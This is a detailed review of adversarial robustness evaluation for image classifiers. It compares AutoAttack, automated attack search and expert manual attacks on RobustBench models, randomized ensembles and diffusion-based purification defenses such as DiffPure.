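| Rank | Paper | Venue | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* | ICML 2024 | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | *MeanSparse* | Preprint, June 2024 | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | Same paper as rank 1, smaller network | ICML 2024 | 71.59% | 71.59% |
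| 4 | *Robust Principles* | BMVC 2023 | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 5 | *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* | ICML 2023 | 70.69% | 70.69% |

None of the 98 entries is dated later than 2024.

The two figures differ for 16 of the 98 models. In eleven cases the difference is between 0.01 and 0.13 points, and it comes from the designers' own evaluation, which added an attack called MultiTargeted to AutoAttack. The other five differences are larger:

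| Model | Underlying network alone | AutoAttack | Best known | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the rank 1 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse on the rank 4 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% | APGD with BPDA |
| Stable neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% | APGD run on the underlying network |
| MixedNUTS, an ensemble | – | 70.08% | 69.71% | The designers' "Adaptive AutoAttack" |
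| k-winners-take-all | – | 18.50% | 7.40% | 30 restarts of Square Attack, plus APGD |

The first three models add something to a network that is already adversarially trained. MeanSparse, for example, removes small deviations of the network's activations from their average, which also removes the gradient there. Each addition made its network 1.0 to 4.7 points more robust when measured with AutoAttack, but 0.6 to 2.4 points less robust when measured with the best known attack. The apparent gains were clearly false, although a slightly better attack on the underlying network could eliminate the smallest of the losses.

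These corrections also change which model ranks first. Under AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse would lead the table and the neural ODE would be fifth instead of sixteenth. RobustBench has a column for flagging entries where AutoAttack may be unreliable, but both MeanSparse entries have a cross there, which means they are not flagged.

The attacks that exposed these models were simple. Both MeanSparse models were broken by BPDA, and the neural ODE by an attack that used its underlying network as a surrogate. A³ can search for both kinds of change, so it might have found these attacks without an expert. Nobody seems to have published a test of this.

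The RobustBench table for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, has 38 entries, and the two figures differ for four of them. Three of the differences are 0.11 points or less. The fourth is again for MeanSparse, whose robust accuracy falls from 44.78% to 42.25% under APGD with BPDA, compared with 42.66% for its underlying network.

### What searching adds

Mao and colleagues tested composite attack search on five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. Chains found by searching separately for each model lowered accuracy by 0.07 to 0.75 points more than AutoAttack did. A chain found on one model and reused on the others lowered it by 0.07 to 0.57 points more than AutoAttack, so most of the benefit did not depend on adapting the attack to the model. The reused chain also needed only 800 gradient computations per image, compared with 4,850 for AutoAttack.

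Their gains on ImageNet were larger, at 1.82 and 2.27 points on two models. (They say that they used 1,000 test images, but a single run on 1,000 images cannot produce a figure such as 40.03%.)

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, present a simpler search called AutoAE. It starts with an empty ensemble $E$ and repeatedly adds the attack $a$, run for $t$ steps, that breaks the most additional images per step:

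$$(a^*,t^*)=\arg\max_{a,t}\ \frac{Q(E+(a,t))-Q(E)}{t},$$

where $Q$ is the share of images that at least one attack in the ensemble breaks. An attack that breaks 60 more images in 100 steps therefore beats one that breaks 90 more in 200.

Liu, Peng and Tang prove that, with this greedy rule, AutoAE breaks at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as many images as the best ensemble with the same candidates and total steps. The proof relies on the fact that any new attack adds less as the ensemble grows, because the others have already broken many of the same images. The guarantee applies only to the model and images used to build the ensemble, and it does not account for attacks missing from the list of candidates.

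A single attack ensemble was built for the ℓ∞ limit, using a network that ranked only 49th on RobustBench, and run unchanged on stronger models. It left accuracy 0.01 to 0.46 points lower than AutoAttack did on 20 CIFAR-10 models, with an average difference of 0.08, and 0.18 to 1.44 points lower on five ImageNet models.

They reported a very different result for an ensemble built specifically for the CIFAR-10 model that then ranked first. It reduced the model's robust accuracy to 46.3%, compared with 66.53% for the general ensemble. If real, this 20-point drop would be the most important result in the paper, because it would mean that AutoAttack badly overstates the robustness of a leading adversarially trained network. But the special ensemble consists of four ordinary attacks with a total of 664 steps, and nothing about it explains such a large drop. RobustBench still listed the model at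 66.56% in April 2026. Until someone reproduces the 46.3% figure, an error is the more likely explanation.

*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) takes another approach. Its method, which has nearly the same name as Yao and colleagues' A³, always runs PGD with the margin loss but learns where to start and which images are worth more effort.

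The attack chooses a starting point by giving each class a random weight and moving the image so that the weighted sum of the class scores rises. Liu, Cheng and colleagues noticed that the weights behind successful attacks followed a pattern that differed from model to model, so their method records which weights worked in the first round and favors similar ones afterwards. It also sorts the images by loss before each round, drops those that look hardest to break, and gives the rest more steps. The share it drops grows by 10 percentage points per round until it reaches 90%, then rises more slowly to 97%.

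On all 47 models, this method lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did, by 0.1 points on average, and it ran each network about a tenth as often. The difference exceeded 0.2 points on only six models. Croce and Hein had tested five of those six, and on each one, accuracy was at least 8 points higher under APGD with cross-entropy than under targeted APGD. The larger gains were thus on models where the choice of loss already made an unusually large difference.

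Another of their experiments supports the same explanation. They reversed the learned starting directions and compared them with random starts. On seven models, the reversed start raised robust accuracy by at most 0.37 points. On four others, including the feature-scattering and interpolation defenses from Croce and Hein's test, the increase was 2.2 to 14.8 points. When the gradient is reliable, PGD finds much the same errors wherever it starts, which leaves little for a search to improve.

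### Search compared with an expert's general attack

MultiTargeted, the attack behind most of the small differences on RobustBench, is the work of Gowal and colleagues and also belongs to the library of composite attack search. Gowal and colleagues, and later Rebuffi and colleagues, used it together with AutoAttack to evaluate their own adversarially trained networks. Both 2022 methods also attacked five of those networks, which gives a comparison on the same models:

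| Network (clean accuracy) | AutoAttack | AutoAttack and MultiTargeted | AutoAE | Liu, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal, WideResNet-70-16 (91.10%) | 65.88% | 65.87% | 65.83% | 65.78% |
| Rebuffi, WideResNet-70-16 (88.54%) | 64.25% | 64.20% | 64.22% | 64.19% |
| Gowal, WideResNet-28-10 (89.48%) | 62.80% | 62.76% | 62.79% | 62.70% |
| Rebuffi, WideResNet-28-10 (87.33%) | 60.75% | 60.73% | 60.71% | 60.66% |
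| Gowal, WideResNet-34-20 (85.64%) | 56.86% | 56.82% | 56.82% | 56.76% |

Adding MultiTargeted lowered AutoAttack's figure by 0.03 points on average. AutoAE's figures were also 0.03 points below AutoAttack's, and those of Liu, Cheng and colleagues were 0.09 points below. The test set has 10,000 images, so these differences amount to about three images for each of the first two and nine for the third.

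The automated methods match or slightly beat the expert's attack, MultiTargeted, on these five networks, but they depend on it. MultiTargeted is one of AutoAE's candidate attacks and fills two of the three positions in Mao and colleagues' reused chain. It is a general attack that nobody adapted to these networks, so the table cannot show what an expert would achieve after studying one of them closely.

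### What the leaderboard leaves out

RobustBench generally accepts only models that have usable gradients, make no random choices and run no optimization loop while classifying. Its maintainers reasonably argue that defenses that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. But the rules also exclude most of the defenses on which A³ and the experts gained the most over AutoAttack. The close agreement on RobustBench is therefore partly a result of its entry rules, and it is no reason to trust AutoAttack on a randomized defense or a detector.

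The "best known" column also does not always show the lowest accuracy that an attack has achieved. RobustBench lists a network by Carmon and colleagues at 59.53% in both columns, although Mao and colleagues had reduced its accuracy to 59.38% by 2020. The leaderboard lists another model, trained by Zhang and colleagues, at 59.64%, while AutoAE reduced that model's accuracy to 59.18%.

A more serious gap is the lack of manual attacks. For 82 of the 98 CIFAR-10 models, the lowest reported robust accuracy is the AutoAttack figure, and a reader cannot tell whether an expert tried to improve on it and failed or nobody tried. The other 16 models have a lower figure, but 12 of those figures come from the designers' own evaluations. The remaining four come from other attacks on the two MeanSparse models, the neural ODE and k-winners-take-all, whose robustness AutoAttack had overstated by 5.9 points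 on average.

The other 82 should not be expected to have a similar error. All four have an unusual component that gives reason for suspicion, while most of the rest are plain adversarially trained networks, on which three separate search methods found errors of only fractions of a point. But those methods used much the same gradient attacks as AutoAttack, so they could miss the same weaknesses.

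## Re-evaluations of randomized defenses

RobustBench generally excludes models with randomized defenses. The randomness adds noise to the attacker's gradients and to the score of a finished attack. Because of the noisy scores, a person or search program comparing two attacks may pick the weaker one by chance.

### Noisy gradients and noisy scores

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that, in tests on diffusion-based defenses, attacks computed under different random choices had a mean correlation of only 0.08, so a gradient from one run poorly predicts the gradient in the next. Averaging gradients over random draws (EOT) reduces the noise, but halving it takes four times as many draws.

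Suppose that an altered image fools a model 60% of the time, always with the same wrong label. The attack's measured success rate then depends on the scoring rule. Scored on a single draw, the attack succeeds 60% of the time. The average of twenty draws is also about 60%, with a standard error of 11 points. A majority vote over twenty draws gives the wrong label 76% of the time, and more draws push this toward 100%. If at least one error in twenty draws counts as a success, the attack fails only about once in 91 million attempts.

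The scoring rule can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Say that attack A fools the model 60% of the time on every image, while attack B always fools it on 70% of the images and never on the rest. Their expected robust accuracies are:

| Scoring rule | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| One draw, or the average of twenty | 40% | 30% |
| Majority vote over twenty draws | 24% | 30% |
| One error in twenty is enough | 0% | 30% |
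| All twenty must be errors | 100% | 30% |

Noisy scores are a particular problem for automated search. A³ starts by comparing 64 candidates on 100 images. If every candidate fooled the model exactly 60% of the time and A³ classified each image once, the highest score would be about 71% by chance. Averaging ten classifications per image would lower that to about 64%. Later rounds retest the leaders on more images, but A³ may already have discarded a better candidate.

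### Later manual breaks

Since 2020, experts have broken three prominent kinds of randomized defense. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) attacked models that transform each image at random. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) attacked ensembles that pick one network at random. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used a mixture of standard techniques to break the most recent of the three defenses, which combines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions.

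| Defense | Designers' claim | Standard attack | Manual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaRT, rebuilt (Imagenette, ε = 16/255) | 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defenses | 52.32% (PGD with BPDA) | 25.24% |
| Tuned random transformations (Imagenette, ε = 16/255) | – | 85.46% (AutoAttack); 70.79% (PGD with EOT) | 6.34% |
| Tuned random transformations (CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255) | – | 61.13% (AutoAttack); 33.83% (PGD with EOT) | 29.91% |
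| Randomized ensemble of two networks (CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255) | About 15 points above adversarial training | 61.10% (PGD on the expected loss) | 40.71% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere (CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255) | 72% | 61.8% (AutoAttack) | 10.9% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere (CIFAR-100, ε = 8/255) | 48% | 47.9% (AutoAttack) | 13.6% |

Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. There is no designers' claim for the tuned transformations because Sitawarin and colleagues built that defense themselves to make sure they were attacking a strong one.

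### Random transformations

BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms) applies many image transformations, such as rotation, blurring and JPEG compression, in random order. Its designers attacked it with BPDA, using a small network to approximate each transformation. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defense, because the original code and weights weren't public, and found that the networks approximated the transformations poorly. Each output pixel could depend only on input pixels within about 11 positions, which is too short a range to approximate a crop of an image 224 pixels wide.

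Treating every transformation as the identity function worked better, leaving 36.49% accuracy. Using exact gradients for the differentiable transformations and BPDA for the rest left 25.24%. An automated tool could have tried both, because A³ already includes the identity function and attack software uses exact gradients whenever the code is differentiable, but somebody would still have had to write the transformations as differentiable code.

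The tuned defense uses only differentiable transformations and averages the model's probabilities over many transformed copies. Against it, Sitawarin and colleagues changed three parts of the usual attack:

- **The loss.** Ordinary EOT computes cross-entropy separately for each draw and averages the gradients. The new attack averages the raw class scores first and then applies the margin loss, which gives less noisy gradients.
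- **The path of the gradient.** In the type of network they attacked, skip connections carry information around each block of layers. The attack halves the gradient that flows through the blocks, a trick from earlier work on making adversarial examples transfer between models. Here the examples have to transfer from the random choices the attacker sampled to new ones.
- **The momentum.** An optimizer called AggMo combines six running averages of past gradients, each with a different memory.

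AggMo alone left 23% accuracy, and the other two changes without momentum left 51%. All three together left 6%, but the attack needed more than a thousand steps before its results leveled off.

Automated search could have found part of this attack. A³ can choose the margin loss and average up to 40 gradients per step, and composite attack search includes PGD with momentum. Sitawarin and colleagues also found that ordinary momentum helped a lot when its constant was well chosen, and automated search is good at that sort of tuning. But none of the three tools includes AggMo or the skip-connection trick, and A³ limits APGD to 500 steps.

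AutoAttack did worse here than plain PGD with EOT, even when Sitawarin and colleagues added EOT to its standard version. Its version for randomized defenses did even worse, leaving 88.62% accuracy on Imagenette, compared with 89.04% without any attack. One reason is that AutoAttack stops at the first misclassification, even if it happened by chance. Counting every such image as broken lowers accuracy under the standard version from 85.46% to 77.34%, still above the 70.79% that PGD with EOT left under the stricter rule of averaging ten runs.

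### How much averaging an attack needs

Some randomized defenses need no averaging at all. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, reran five earlier expert attacks with one random sample per step:

| Defense | Expert attack's success | Gradients used | Success with one sample per step | Gradients used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 100% | 30,000 | 99.0% | 1,000 |
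| Random resizing and padding | 100% | 30,000 | 100% | 200 |
| Random activation pruning | 100% | 5,000 | 100% | 500 |
| k-winners-take-all | 100% | 100,000 | 98.4% | 40,000 |
| The Odds Are Odd | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% | 4,000 |

With a small step size, the image barely changes between steps, so a long run of steps averages over the random choices anyway. A program can search over both the number of steps and the step size. The results don't show that plain PGD would have been enough, though, because Gao and colleagues kept the experts' other changes, such as logit matching against The Odds Are Odd. They also found that averaging does help against more heavily randomized defenses.

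The 100,000 gradients for k-winners-take-all are an underestimate. According to the appendix to the paper, the experts' released code averages 100 noisy samples at first, 1,000 from the 20th step and 20,000 from the 40th. Over 100 steps, that comes to about 1.2 million. It is also less than the two million implied by the experts' own description. (The noise here is the experts' own, since the defense itself is not random.)

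Gao and colleagues also argue that random preprocessing protects a model less as the model learns to ignore it. In their example, two classes of numbers are normally distributed around −1 and 1 with standard deviation 1. The classifier uses only the sign, and the attacker may shift a number by 1. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Retraining then moves the classifier's threshold from 0 to 1, and a majority vote over many draws removes the remaining noise.

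| Version | Clean accuracy | Still correct after attack, among inputs correct before it | Still correct after attack, among all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Random shift, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, which rises when they add the random shift and falls back as the model recovers its clean accuracy. The last column, the product of the two before it, never changes. At this attack strength, the defense seems to help only because it makes the model misclassify some vulnerable inputs before the attack begins.

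### Randomized ensembles

In 2020, Pinot and colleagues proposed a defense that chooses randomly between two networks for each input. They trained the first with ordinary adversarial training and the second on adversarial examples computed for the first. Because there are only two networks, an attacker can compute the expected loss exactly, so more EOT samples could not have improved the standard attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that the expected loss is the wrong objective for an attack to maximize.

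Suppose, for example, that the model picks one of two linear classifiers with equal probability, and the attacker can move the input a distance of at most 1. Moving it 0.9 to the right fools the first classifier, and moving it 0.9 upward fools the second. If the attacker moves it the full distance to the right, the model errs half the time. If the attacker moves it the full distance diagonally, it goes only 0.71 in each direction and fools neither classifier. Yet if each classifier's score changes by 1 per unit of distance, the average cross-entropy is 0.60 for the diagonal move and 0.54 for the move to the right. An attack that maximizes the expected loss therefore chooses the diagonal move.

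Dbouk and Shanbhag's replacement, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), considers one network at a time, starting with the one the model uses most. It estimates the direction to that network's nearest class boundary, adds a step in that direction to the change so far, and keeps the result only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. For ensembles of binary linear classifiers, they proved that ARC finds an adversarial example whenever one exists and all the classifiers are correct on the clean input, a guarantee the standard attack lacks.

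On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, ARC lowered accuracy by 14 to 20 points more than the standard attack on all five network types tested. A single adversarially trained network of the type in the table kept 45.66% accuracy, so the two-network ensemble, at 40.71%, did worse than one network alone. Adding a random start and ten restarts made the standard attack slightly weaker, leaving 62.95% accuracy instead of 61.10%, because it kept the restart with the highest loss.

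A search that scores attacks by accuracy could have found much of this weakness by using one network as a surrogate. The best ensembles used the first network about 90% of the time, and PGD on that network alone reduced its accuracy to 45.66%. Even if the second network had classified all the resulting images correctly, the ensemble's accuracy would have been only about 0.9 × 45.66 + 10 = 51%. An existing attack would therefore have achieved half of ARC's improvement. ARC's step-by-step procedure was new, and none of the three automated tools could have assembled it from its own library.

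Not every randomized ensemble fails this way. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* describes one made of diverse networks that resisted PGD without EOT, but AutoAttack reduced its robust accuracy to slightly below the average of its members. In 2023, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* gave conditions under which random selection can help and introduced a new way to train randomized ensembles.

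### Ensemble everything everywhere

This defense, by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, gives the network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. Classifiers attached to different layers each score the classes, and CrossMax combines the scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score across the layers from that class's scores, and keeps the third-highest value for each class. Attacks on the model produced changes to the image that looked like the target class, which people often take as a sign of robustness.

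Zhang and colleagues trained the defense with its official code and added one change after another:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Replace CrossMax with a plain average while computing the attack | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Add EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Hinge loss, more steps and up to 100 EOT samples | 11.3% | 13.8% |

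Pooling this attack with an adapted version of APGD gave the final figures of 10.9% and 13.6%. All results are averages over ten runs on 100 test images.

Every change except replacing CrossMax was a change of settings. On CIFAR-10, those settings account for about 29 points of the 50.5-point gap between AutoAttack and the last row, although they might have helped less with CrossMax still in place. A³ could not have just deleted CrossMax, because CrossMax changes the dimensions by turning several rows of scores into one. A person saw that a plain average would work in its place, and a tool with that substitution in its library could have tried it too.

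An earlier version of the report on the manual attack gave near-zero accuracy, but its code contained an error. It ran PGD in up to 20 rounds and measured the limit in each round from the previous round's result, so the changes could add up to more than the limit. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found changes of 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and the code allowed up to 160/255. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error and now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program. A new attack needs this kind of check more than an established tool does, because fewer people have used its code.

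Fort still disputes how weak the defense is. He measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 with a version that combines all 54 layers of a larger setup. He considers this version much stronger than the one Zhang and colleagues attacked. Both figures can be right because they are for different models. He also objects to counting an attack as successful when people also see the new class in the altered image. At a lecture, he showed two altered images with a short list of labels, and the audience mostly agreed with the model that a house was a road and the sea was a mountain. Two images are not much evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their adversarial changes were recognizable.

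### Defenses from 2025 and 2026

Designers of newer randomized defenses report attacks with EOT, but they often stop adding samples before the results level off. In *DRIFT* (2025), raising the number of EOT samples from 5 to 20 lowered the defense's accuracy by about 19 points at ε = 8/255. The increase from 10 to 20 samples accounted for 6.34 of those points, so 20 was probably not enough, and a program could have kept doubling the number.

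*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses, 76.10% under PGD with 100 steps, and 81.81% under Square Attack. The designers take Square Attack's weaker result as a sign that the gradients are informative. This is weaker evidence for a randomized model, because noise also disrupts query-based attacks like Square Attack. The designers do not present 76.63% as the worst case, and their transfer attacks suggested that a stronger adaptive attack might lower it. No outside expert seems to have published an attack on this defense yet.

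Averaging can also help attackers who see only the model's outputs. In a test reported in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), Square Attack averaged up to ten queries at each step and succeeded almost 80% of the time against one older randomized defense and about 70% against two others. The paper's own defense, which randomly rescales the class scores, held up better, but the paper notes that a wider range of scales only forces the attacker to average more queries. The attacker in this test had no access to the network's internals, so the test provides little evidence about white-box robustness.

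### What should count as a success

Sitawarin and colleagues average accuracy over ten runs, which estimates how often a single attempt will work. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues instead that the defended model is the average of its outputs over all random choices, so an error on one draw is noise unless the average is also wrong. By this standard, an attacker must test an image with enough draws to estimate that average before claiming success.

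Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one error. If the model classifies the image correctly with probability $p$ each time, it gets all $N$ attempts right with probability $p^N$. A deterministic model always gives the same answer, so resubmitting the image doesn't help the attacker. Counting one error in many attempts as a successful attack is realistic for a spam filter that lets anyone resend a message, but it exaggerates the danger for a system that allows only one attempt.

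The choice has already changed a published comparison. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, criticize earlier work for counting an attack on a diffusion-based defense as successful at the first error. They retested DiffAttack, an earlier attack of this kind, on fresh random draws and compared it with their own:

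| Scoring | DiffAttack | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Figure in the original DiffAttack paper | 46.88% | – |
| One fresh draw | 55.49% | 45.69% |
| Average output of fifty fresh draws | 61.57% | 42.75% |

DiffAttack's published figure is only 1.2 points above the new attack's result on one draw. When both attacks are scored the same way, the gap is 9.8 points on one draw and 18.8 on fifty. More draws help one attack and hurt the other because averaging turns an image that usually fools the model into a reliable success, and one that rarely does into a failure. Testing with only one draw can also make a defense look too robust, as happened with a purification defense in work by Kassis and colleagues that *Auto-ART* (2026) cites.

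Lucas and colleagues propose avoiding the dispute by making the defense deterministic wherever possible. They tested this on randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. With about five or more copies, reusing the same noise for every image gave almost the same accuracy under PGD as drawing fresh noise. The original defense uses 100 copies. Most of the robustness therefore came from combining several predictions rather than from unpredictable noise. However, fixing the noise invalidates smoothing's mathematical guarantee, which assumes fresh random samples.

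A deterministic copy also lets evaluators search directly for errors that gradients miss. Lucas and colleagues did this for k-winners-take-all by checking a grid of points in small slices of the space around each image. Of the images that at least one of their methods could break, the grid search broke 95%, while one run of PGD broke 63% and twenty runs broke 91%. On an undefended network, ten runs of PGD broke every image that any method could. Comparing grid search with PGD requires no knowledge of how the defense works, so a program could do it first to test whether its gradient attacks are reliable.

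## Re-evaluations of purification and other test-time defenses

A purification defense tries to remove the attacker's changes before the classifier sees the image. The best-known recent purification defenses use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Like other randomized defenses, they give the attacker noisy gradients and scores. They also make exact gradients so computationally demanding that early evaluations used approximations, and some of the resulting accuracy figures were more than 20 percentage points too high.

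### How a diffusion model cleans an image

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built one into a defense called DiffPure, which works in three stages:

1. It adds random noise to the input, enough to drown out the attacker's changes.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise in many small steps.
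3. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

If $x$ is the input and $z$ is noise with standard deviation 1 in every pixel, the first stage computes

$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,z,$$

where α falls from 1 toward 0 as the defender adds more noise. With the usual noise schedule, DiffPure's setting for CIFAR-10 gives an α of about 0.90, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, ε = 8/255 lets the attacker move a pixel by 0.063. The noise is typically five times as large.

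Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more alike. But too much noise erases the object in the picture. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) measured this trade-off on ImageNet. As the number of noise steps rose from 50 to 150, robust accuracy under its attack rose from 12.46% to 28.13%. At 200 steps it fell to 26.83%, and by then clean accuracy had fallen from 71.88% to 65.62%.

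### Why the gradient needs so much memory

To compute a gradient, software normally stores all of a network's intermediate results and then works backward through them. DiffPure runs its denoising network about 100 times for each CIFAR-10 image, and each run adds more results to store. Kang and colleagues measured the memory use for a batch of 16 images. Ordinary gradient computation took 14.5 GB for 5 denoising steps and 38.8 GB for 20, and 30 steps didn't fit on a 49 GB graphics card. At that rate, 100 steps would need roughly 170 GB.

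Nie and colleagues avoided the problem with the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process governed by a differential equation. It solves a second equation backward in time to recover the intermediate images and the gradient together. The images don't have to be stored, so memory use stays constant. But a computer solves both equations in finite steps, so the recovered images can differ from the ones the defense produced, which makes the gradient inaccurate.

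They tested for this error in two ways. In a one-variable example with a known answer, the error shrank as the steps got smaller. In DiffPure itself, cutting the step size tenfold barely changed the measured robustness. Neither test compared the adjoint gradient with the true gradient of the full defense.

Checkpointing is slower but exact. The program keeps only the image $x_t$ after each denoising step. To work backward, it reruns a single step $f$, computes that step's gradient, frees the memory and moves on to the step before it:

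$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t+1}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}\cdot\frac{\partial f(x_{t+1})}{\partial x_{t+1}}.$$

Denoising counts down, so $x_{t+1}$ comes before $x_t$. This gives the gradient of the computation the defense actually ran, provided each rerun uses the same random noise. Kang and colleagues needed 2.8 GB for 20 steps and only 3.9 GB for 1,000.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead used a surrogate that removes the same total amount of noise in a few large steps. This process is short enough for its ordinary gradient to fit in a graphics card's memory. The gradient only approximates that of the full defense, but computing it doesn't require an equation solver to reconstruct the path.

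### How far DiffPure's accuracy fell

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with both the standard version of AutoAttack and the one for randomized defenses, and reported the lower of the two accuracies. On CIFAR-10 this was 70.64%, about 5 points above the best adversarially trained network of the same type that used no extra training data. In a separate test with Square Attack, accuracy was 85.42%, which they took as direct evidence that gradient masking was not a problem.

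Later attacks reduced accuracy much further. The most extreme result comes from an attack in *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) that makes broad, smooth changes to the image. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced the accuracy of a DiffPure variant to 0.0%. The attack keeps the altered image looking similar to the original instead of limiting the change to each pixel, so its threat model differs from that of the other rows below.

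| Attack | Gradients | Dataset and ε | Steps | EOT samples | Test images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack (Nie and colleagues) | Adjoint | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 100 | 20 | 512 | 70.64% |
| PGD (Lee and Kim) | Adjoint | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 200 | 20 | 512 | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack (Lee and Kim) | Surrogate | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 100 | 20 | 512 | 63.60% |
| PGD (Lee and Kim) | Surrogate | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 200 | 20 | 512 | 46.84% |
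| DiffAttack (Kang and colleagues) | Checkpointing | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 100 | 20 | 512 | 46.88% |
| Low-frequency attack (Kassis and colleagues), run in *TARO* | – | CIFAR-10, no pixel limit | – | 20 | – | 0.0% |
| AutoAttack (Nie and colleagues) | Adjoint | ImageNet, 4/255 | 100 | 20 | 512 | 40.93% |
| DiffAttack (Kang and colleagues) | Checkpointing | ImageNet, 4/255 | 100 | 20 | 512 | 28.13% |

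Kang and colleagues state that they tested DiffAttack on 512 images and averaged over three random seeds. But all nine results in their main comparison with Nie and colleagues' attack are whole multiples of 1/64 (46.88% is 30/64, and 28.13% is 18/64), which would be very unlikely with 512 images. If they used 64 images for this comparison, the standard error is about 6 points instead of 2.

### Gradients, samples and objectives

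Better gradients explain most of the drop in accuracy. Lee and Kim ran the same PGD attack twice, changing only how they computed the gradient, and accuracy fell by 27.5 points. With AutoAttack, the same change lowered accuracy by only 7.0 points, from Nie and colleagues' 70.64% to Lee and Kim's 63.60%.

Wrong gradients had also made the weaker attack look stronger. AutoAttack looked about 4 points stronger than PGD with adjoint gradients, but PGD was 17 points stronger with surrogate gradients. Anyone choosing between the two attacks by testing them on DiffPure in 2022 would therefore have chosen the weaker one.

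The effect of more random samples is harder to isolate. Nie and colleagues chose 20 samples because further averaging no longer lowered accuracy, but they tested this with adjoint gradients, and averaging cannot correct a consistent error in the gradient. *ADBM* (2024) re-evaluated DiffPure using exact gradients, with more steps and samples than an earlier checkpointed attack. Accuracy was 45.83%, compared with 51.13% under Lee and Kim's method and 71.29% in Nie and colleagues' original evaluation. All three figures are for a larger classifier than the one in the table. Extra steps and samples can therefore account for at most 5.3 points of the 25.5-point drop, and part of that 5.3 must be due to the exact gradient.

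DiffAttack also introduced a new objective. Kang and colleagues worried that the gradient would vanish or explode on its way back through thousands of layers, so they added a loss at intermediate steps:

$$L=L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[d(x_t,x'_t)\big].$$

Here $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss, $x_t$ is the image while the defense is adding noise, $x'_t$ is the image at the same noise level while the defense is removing noise, and $d$ is the distance between them. The attacker tries to increase this distance so that the diffusion model reconstructs the wrong image.

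At ε = 8/255, this objective made no visible difference. Accuracy was 46.88% under DiffAttack and 46.84% under Lee and Kim's plain PGD. DiffAttack looks even weaker in Du and colleagues' later retest on fresh random draws.

The comparison is less clear under a limit on the overall size of the change (the ℓ2 norm, with ε = 0.5), where DiffAttack left 64.06% robust accuracy and Lee and Kim's PGD left 79.45%. The new objective, the exact gradients or a more generous way of counting successes may each have contributed to DiffAttack's lower figure.

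### Why BPDA did not solve the problem

Before these re-evaluations, many researchers treated BPDA as the strongest attack on purifiers. They usually used the identity function as the stand-in for the whole purifier. Lee and Kim compared BPDA with gradients that pass through the purifier or a shortened copy of it:

| Defense | BPDA | Gradients through the purifier |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
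| GDMP (diffusion model) | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP (closely related to diffusion models) | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO (no diffusion model) | 47.18% | 0.00% |

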